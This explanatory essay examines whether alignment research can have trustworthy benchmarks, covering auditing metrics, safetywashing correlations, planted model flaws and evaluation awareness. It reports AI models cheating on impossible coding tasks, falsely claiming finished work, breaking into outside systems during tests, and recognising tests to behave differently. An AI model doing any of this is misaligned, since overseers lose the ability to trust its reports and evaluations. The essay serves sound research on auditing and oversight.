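Anthropic also cautions that the result of the weak-to-strong study does not mean that current models are general-purpose alignment scientists, because the team deliberately picked a problem with a single objective measure of success, and most alignment problems are much less tidy.

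## Can alignment research have a score it can trust?

The agents in Anthropic's contests could make progress because people had already chosen benchmarks for them to improve on. Researchers disagree about whether the rest of alignment research could or should have such a measure.

### A number for auditing tools

Samuel Marks, who had helped run the auditing game with four human teams, proposed a score for alignment auditing in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (2025). Alignment auditing is the search for hidden or unintended behaviour in a model. Marks compared his field unfavourably with others in machine learning. People who design network architectures try to lower perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, and people who design reinforcement learning algorithms try to raise the average reward in standard environments. Both measures are imperfect,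 but researchers agree that improving them is usually progress.

Without such a measure, Marks argued, newcomers don't know what to work on, and nobody can tell which approaches deserve more money and people. A few senior researchers steer the field, although they have limited time and disagree with one another. Researchers rely mainly on colleagues' reactions to a paper to learn whether the project worked. John Pierce made a similar complaint about speech recognition in 1969.

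Marks proposes scoring a tool by how much it helps an AI agent audit models. Researchers would have the agent investigate a standard set of models with known flaws many times, first without the tool and then with it. The tool's score would be the rise in the agent's success rate. Some researchers build tools that compare two versions of a model, for instance before and after a stage of training, and check whether the reported differences look sensible. Under Marks's measure, they would instead check whether the tool helps an agent discover that a model trained to write insecure code has also started to misbehave elsewhere. Sheshadri and colleagues later built a test of this kind, AuditBench.

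Marks claimed only that the measure had "the right shape". At the time, he said, his team had only one good model for open-ended audits, and had used it both to tune its agents and to test them. Using the same model for both is especially risky in auditing, which is mostly a matter of thinking of the right hypothesis. A researcher who knows the hidden flaw may accidentally write instructions that point the agent towards it. He also said the test models would have to change as AI systems change.

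### Are bad metrics worse than none?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied in the comments that a "numbers-go-up science" is a contradiction in terms. He argued that great science replaces the concepts people use to describe a subject, and that no score can compare the old concepts with the new ones. Ngo thinks alignment is a serious problem partly because machine learning researchers pursue scores instead of explanations of how AI systems think. He therefore thinks that making alignment research more like the rest of machine learning would take it in the wrong direction.

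Marks answered that solving a problem nobody else can solve is a good way to show that an insight is real. The physicists who built the atomic bomb convinced people that they understood the atom by producing a far larger explosion per gram than anyone had thought possible. Ngo replied that the bigger the advance, the harder it is to name beforehand the problems it will solve. Listing the puzzles in biology that Darwin's theory would explain would have required more or less inventing the theory first. Ngo also considered most of the losses on Marks's list healthy. Junior researchers ought to be unsure what to work on, because the field is confusing, and a bad metric would give them unjustified confidence.

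At this point the two disagreed less than they seemed to. Marks agreed that bad metrics are worse than none, and said he had criticised other researchers for proposing problems that he thought were bad guides for the field. He was defending one metric, the success rate of auditing agents, and asked whether Ngo thought that it was bad, that nobody could yet devise a good metric, or that metrics always do harm. Ngo's comments don't discuss the auditing metric in any detail, so the exchange doesn't settle whether it is a bad one.

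The history of benchmarks partly supports each of them. In 1987 a statistical method that linguists despised won DARPA's speech test, and in 2020 AlphaFold2 transformed protein prediction without anyone having to change CASP's scoring. So an old test can detect a radical advance. But in those fields everyone already agreed on what it meant to transcribe a sentence or locate an atom, while people who study hidden goals have no such agreement. If a later theory shows that models don't have goals in the sense researchers now imagine, a test with one planted goal per model will have been measuring the wrong thing.

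Two other commenters accepted the idea but doubted that a precise number would add much. Fabien Roger thought that the difficulty and most of the value lay in building good test models. Roger expected a tool to fail almost completely on some models and succeed almost completely on others, so a rise from 50% to 60% would matter little. Marks replied that he took gradual gains more seriously than Roger did, and that agents are still necessary because human auditors can't play the same game twice. AuditBench later gave Roger's expectation some support, since adding one tool turned near-certain failure on a single behaviour into near-certain success.

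Ryan Greenblatt worried that the test models would differ too much from the dangerous ones. Current models are bad at hiding information, so ordinary questioning works well on them, but he does not expect it to work on the systems that matter most. Good test models have also taken a lot of work to build. Marks estimated that the one in the auditing game took one person 8 to 12 months of full-time work, though he thought a second would take 1.5 to 3 months.

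### When nobody can observe the target

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, give a more general reason for doubting the field's measures. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. They examine a plan in which AI agents do the research needed to show that the next, more capable agent is safe. Their argument has five steps:

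1. The question is whether the new agent secretly pursues goals of its own. Nobody can find out by putting it where it could do serious harm and waiting to see what it does.
2. Researchers therefore study proxies, such as honesty tests, model organisms and signals from inside the model.
3. Someone must judge what results on the proxies imply about the real question. This judgment has no clear criteria, and people tend to get it wrong in systematic ways.
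4. Someone must also combine many results, whose errors may have a common cause.
5. Other sciences correct bad judgments by trying again. Here, the error may come to light only after people have released a dangerous system.

The first step is true of the worst failures but not of all. Companies have released models with flaws that users then discovered. The appendix to *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* suggests using such models as test cases. An auditor could try to find the flattery in a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew, or Claude 3.7 Sonnet's tendency to cheat on programming tasks. Developers can also use real failures to correct their assessments. In September 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", after Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests.

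But these answers are incomplete, because they include only the problems that people noticed. They would leave out a model that successfully hid its goals, for example. So although researchers can check whether a problem that an auditor reports is real, they can't check whether the auditor has found every problem.

For the third step, Bowkis and colleagues cite physicists' long belief in the ether, a substance that was supposed to carry light. The example shows that experts can share a mistake for decades, but an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 eventually corrected this one. The example therefore supports the argument only when combined with the fifth step, that alignment researchers can't safely learn in this way. They can with weak models, where mistakes do little harm, but they can't check whether a method that works on those models will still work on a much more capable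 one.

A score for the model alone also leaves out the product around it. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, imagine two medical services built on the same model. One passes on the model's first answer about a drug, while the other makes the model ask about allergies and current medicines before it answers. No test of the model alone can distinguish them. The researchers also examined 16 benchmarks and found none that scored whether an answer helps the user check it.

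Here is a numerical example of the fourth step. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals). Ten studies each give a reassuring result 80% of the time if the model is safe and 40% of the time if it is scheming. If the studies are independent and all ten give reassuring results, the odds in favour of safety are 2¹⁰ to 1, and the chance of scheming is 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten share a fault that makes them reassuring whatever the model is like. The chance of ten reassuring results is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8¹⁰, or 19.7%, for a safe model and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4¹⁰, or 10.0%, for a scheming one. The chance of scheming is therefore 10.0/(19.7 + 10.0), or about 34%. After ten more reassuring studies with the same possible fault, it would rise to about 48%, because even a safe model would rarely pass 20 sound studies in a row, which makes the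 shared fault a more likely explanation.

Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems that do research to make all this worse. Developers train models on human approval, so the errors that remain are ones people tend to miss, and copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes. They cite company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible programming tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing a task in 29% of attempts. These figures show that models misreport their work, but people could measure this only because they knew the tasks were impossible. The figures are weaker evidence about subtle errors of judgment, which nobody has counted.

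The argument applies to the overall verdict that a system is safe. Benchmarks can still be useful for narrower comparisons, such as Marks's measure of which tool finds more planted flaws. Bowkis and colleagues themselves recommend practising on tasks with known answers. Some of these tasks are easy for an expert to judge but hard for other people, so the expert can supply the answer key. Others are finished research projects whose results came out too late to be in a model's training data.

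### Safety scores that rise with capability

Researchers can at least check whether a proxy for safety measures anything besides general capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) did this for dozens of benchmarks. Its title means presenting an ordinary improvement in capability as an advance in safety.

They first gave each of 26 chat models a capability score. To calculate it, they put results from 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning on a common scale and found the weighted sum that best separates the models (the first principal component). This score captured 71% of the variation in the results. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, always counting a higher score as safer, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

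| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts; used in research on overseeing stronger models | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral rules | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science; also used in oversight research | 0.78 |
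| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing disguised harmful requests | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Not seeking power in text adventures | −0.46 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability, so a company could raise its score on them by training a larger model. Sycophancy got worse as models became more capable. The WMDP result is almost true by definition, because the benchmark counts correct answers as unsafe.

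The choice of metric can determine whether a test of calibration mostly measures accuracy. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. A model that is always 90% sure and is right 90% of the time gets 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9², or 0.09. A model that is always 60% sure and is right 60% of the time gets 0.24. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the more accurate model gets the better score. Across language models, performance on the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20.

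A benchmark whose scores correlate highly with capability can still measure safety. Truthfulness, for example, may matter a great deal and also improve as models do. Ren and colleagues conclude that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that making models larger will not solve. Researchers can also remove the effect of capability by applying every method to the same model, as in the contests between Anthropic's agents, but Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep doing this once a benchmark becomes popular.

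Later studies mostly agree that the answer depends on the benchmark. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose dangerous tools, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) tested eight models that operate phones. General capability correlated at 0.91 with one component of the results but at only 0.24 with a conditional measure of safety.

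In the most detailed follow-up, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), Wang, Han and colleagues ran four safety benchmarks for agents on up to 22 models. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of agents' actions and labels them safe or unsafe. Its main metric is the harmonic mean of precision and recall for the "unsafe" label. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, which gives a score of 2 × 0.527/1.527, or 0.69. Five of the 21 models tested on R-Judge scored lower.

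Another of the four, AgentHarm, counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the least capable models in the study, got the top score on it, but recognised only 4% of the harmless records in R-Judge as harmless. An early comparison of seven models had suggested a general trade-off between the two benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. The correlation between capability and resistance to jailbreaks was just as unstable. It was 0.08 among the original models and 0.34 in a larger group of 41, while Ren and colleagues had found negative values. Anyone who reports such a correlation should therefore say which models it comes from.

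### Planted flaws and natural ones

Planting a flaw gives researchers a known answer. It also lets them control other influences, which *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes as difficult with natural misalignment. But planting can leave marks that a natural flaw would not.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models that researchers had each trained on a narrow subject. It compared a model's internal activity on random web text before and after this training, averaging the change over the first five tokens. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the change translated into words such as "culinary", although the text had nothing to do with food. An AI agent given these clues identified the general subject of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the model.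 Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace, though it sometimes also weakened the planted behaviour.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks in small models: false beliefs about cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, then tried four tools for reading a model's internals. How well a tool worked still depended heavily on the training method, and the ranking of the methods changed with the quirk, the tool and the base model.

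One of the seven methods was meant to be more realistic. It mixed the quirk into the data for an ordinary stage of the model's original training instead of adding a separate stage at the end. Quirks planted this way were often among the hardest to detect, though those learned by imitating another model's answers were usually harder still. Szablewski and colleagues conclude that scores on current model organisms are weak evidence of how well the tools would work elsewhere. Their models have only about a billion parameters, and nobody has compared planted flaws directly with natural ones, because that would require knowing what the natural ones are.

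Planting a flaw in a model can also make the flaw harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) point out that the training used to plant it often damages the rest of the model. In one published collection, models trained to follow a secret rule for deciding whether to buy a car answered only "yes" or "no", even when asked for an explanation. Among 19 of the models with quirks about cakes, food and submarines, the logit lens, which translates a model's internal activity into words, worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). A tool could therefore fail the test because the training had damaged the test model.

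These errors point in opposite directions, so discounting every score can't correct for them. A better remedy is to check the test models. Wang, Bau and Wallace reviewed 11 earlier studies and found that all had measured how often the planted behaviour appeared, but none had fully reported whether the model could still hold a normal conversation. They also suggest an easy repair, averaging the flawed model's parameters with those of the original. Giving the original more weight restores the model's abilities but weakens the flaw, so the maker has to find a balance.

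### Models that recognise a test

A language model, unlike an image classifier, may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently. It could behave better because it expects to be judged, or worse because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

Current models can recognise tests fairly well. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 413 records from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

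Li and colleagues tested whether models can recognize a test when asked. They did not measure how often models consider the question unprompted, and they had to assume that the models answered honestly. Their records of real use came from public sources, which may not resemble a company's actual traffic. The result also depended partly on which model had written the records. It is still consistent with *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), in which a simple classifier could separate test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of all six models studied.

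Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that remarked on being tested also refused more requests, which inflated their safety scores. This is only an association, since an obviously dangerous request may prompt both the remark and the refusal. Experiments that alter a model's awareness give better evidence. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), changing awareness inside the model shifted safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the shift varied between models. Adding or removing remarks about tests in the written reasoning of open models had little or no effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding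 that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities, so a high score for recognition does not show that a model games its tests.

Evaluators have begun to distrust some results because models may recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic decided not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios that tempt a model to commit blackmail and other crimes, because the model often said that it was being tested (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Scheming research*, Apollo Research's list of its tests of unreleased models, records that Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes an outside evaluator that declined because the model appeared to recognise the tests. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 was often aware of being tested and did not always say so.

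Fresh questions expose memorised answers, but they do not stop a model from recognising a test. A new set of blackmail scenarios in the old style will look as artificial as the old set. The withheld items would have to be indistinguishable from real use, which is hardest to achieve for the rare and extreme situations that matter most. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) therefore calls for access to models' internals, where evaluators may find signs that are not visible in behaviour. But to test whether such a method works, researchers would again need models whose flaws they know.

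### Which problems meet the conditions?

Shared tasks in speech, images and protein structure had four advantages: known answers, automatic scoring, withheld data of the same kind as the cases people cared about, and cheap repetition. Alignment problems meet these conditions to different degrees:

| Problem | Known answers | Automatic scoring | Withheld data like the real cases | Cheap repetition |
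|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak resistance | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Yes |
| Interpretability | For planted facts and predicted effects | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Deception | For simple lies | Mostly | No | Yes |
| Auditing | For planted flaws | Mostly | No | Yes, once the test models exist |
| Oversight of stronger models | For stand-ins | Yes, for stand-ins | No | Yes, for stand-ins |

Jailbreak resistance comes closest to the older benchmarks. A model either helps with a harmful request or doesn't, and AI judges largely agree about which. In the study by Wang, Han and colleagues, scores from two judges had a correlation of 0.98. Organisers can keep a hidden test set of realistic attacks, because real attackers also write prompts. But attackers invent new methods, so a fixed set goes out of date. When the researchers used a single well-known jailbreak, 11 of 22 models refused every request,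 so they had to add two more jailbreaks to tell those models apart. A benchmark also has to include harmless requests, or a model that refuses everything will get the top score.

Interpretability research meets the conditions when it asks a narrow question. In MIB, for example, a program checks whether changing certain features changes the model's answer as predicted. A claim to have found everything important inside a model doesn't meet them, because nobody has a complete list to compare it with.

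To test for deception, researchers can ask a model a factual question in neutral circumstances and again when it has a reason to lie. If it gives the right answer only the first time, the contradiction provides the ground truth for scoring the second answer as a lie, and running thousands of such pairs costs little. A model that lies only when it believes nobody is checking would pass, and this is the kind of deception people fear most. The score would become less informative as models got better at recognizing tests, even if the questions never leaked.

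Auditing tests have known answers only because researchers plant flaws in the models. Organisers could also test auditors on natural flaws by copying CASP, which collects predictions before the answers are public. Auditors would file their findings before a company releases a model, and organisers would score them a year later against the problems that users had discovered. This would avoid testing an AI auditor on old cases, such as GPT-4o's flattery, that may appear in its training data. The process would be slow, and auditors would get no credit for finding flaws that users never noticed.

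Oversight of stronger models is the furthest from meeting the conditions, since the systems people will need to oversee don't exist yet. Researchers use stand-ins, such as a weak model supervising a stronger one, or non-experts judging answers to questions that an expert can mark. These tests have answer keys and are easy to repeat, so researchers can use them to compare methods. But two of the commonly used data sets, GPQA and QuALITY, are among those that Ren and colleagues found most closely tied to capability. Unless everyone uses the same models, a higher score on them may come from a better model instead of better supervision. Stand-ins also rely on someone knowing the right answer, so they don't test oversight on questions where no person knows it, which is the real problem.
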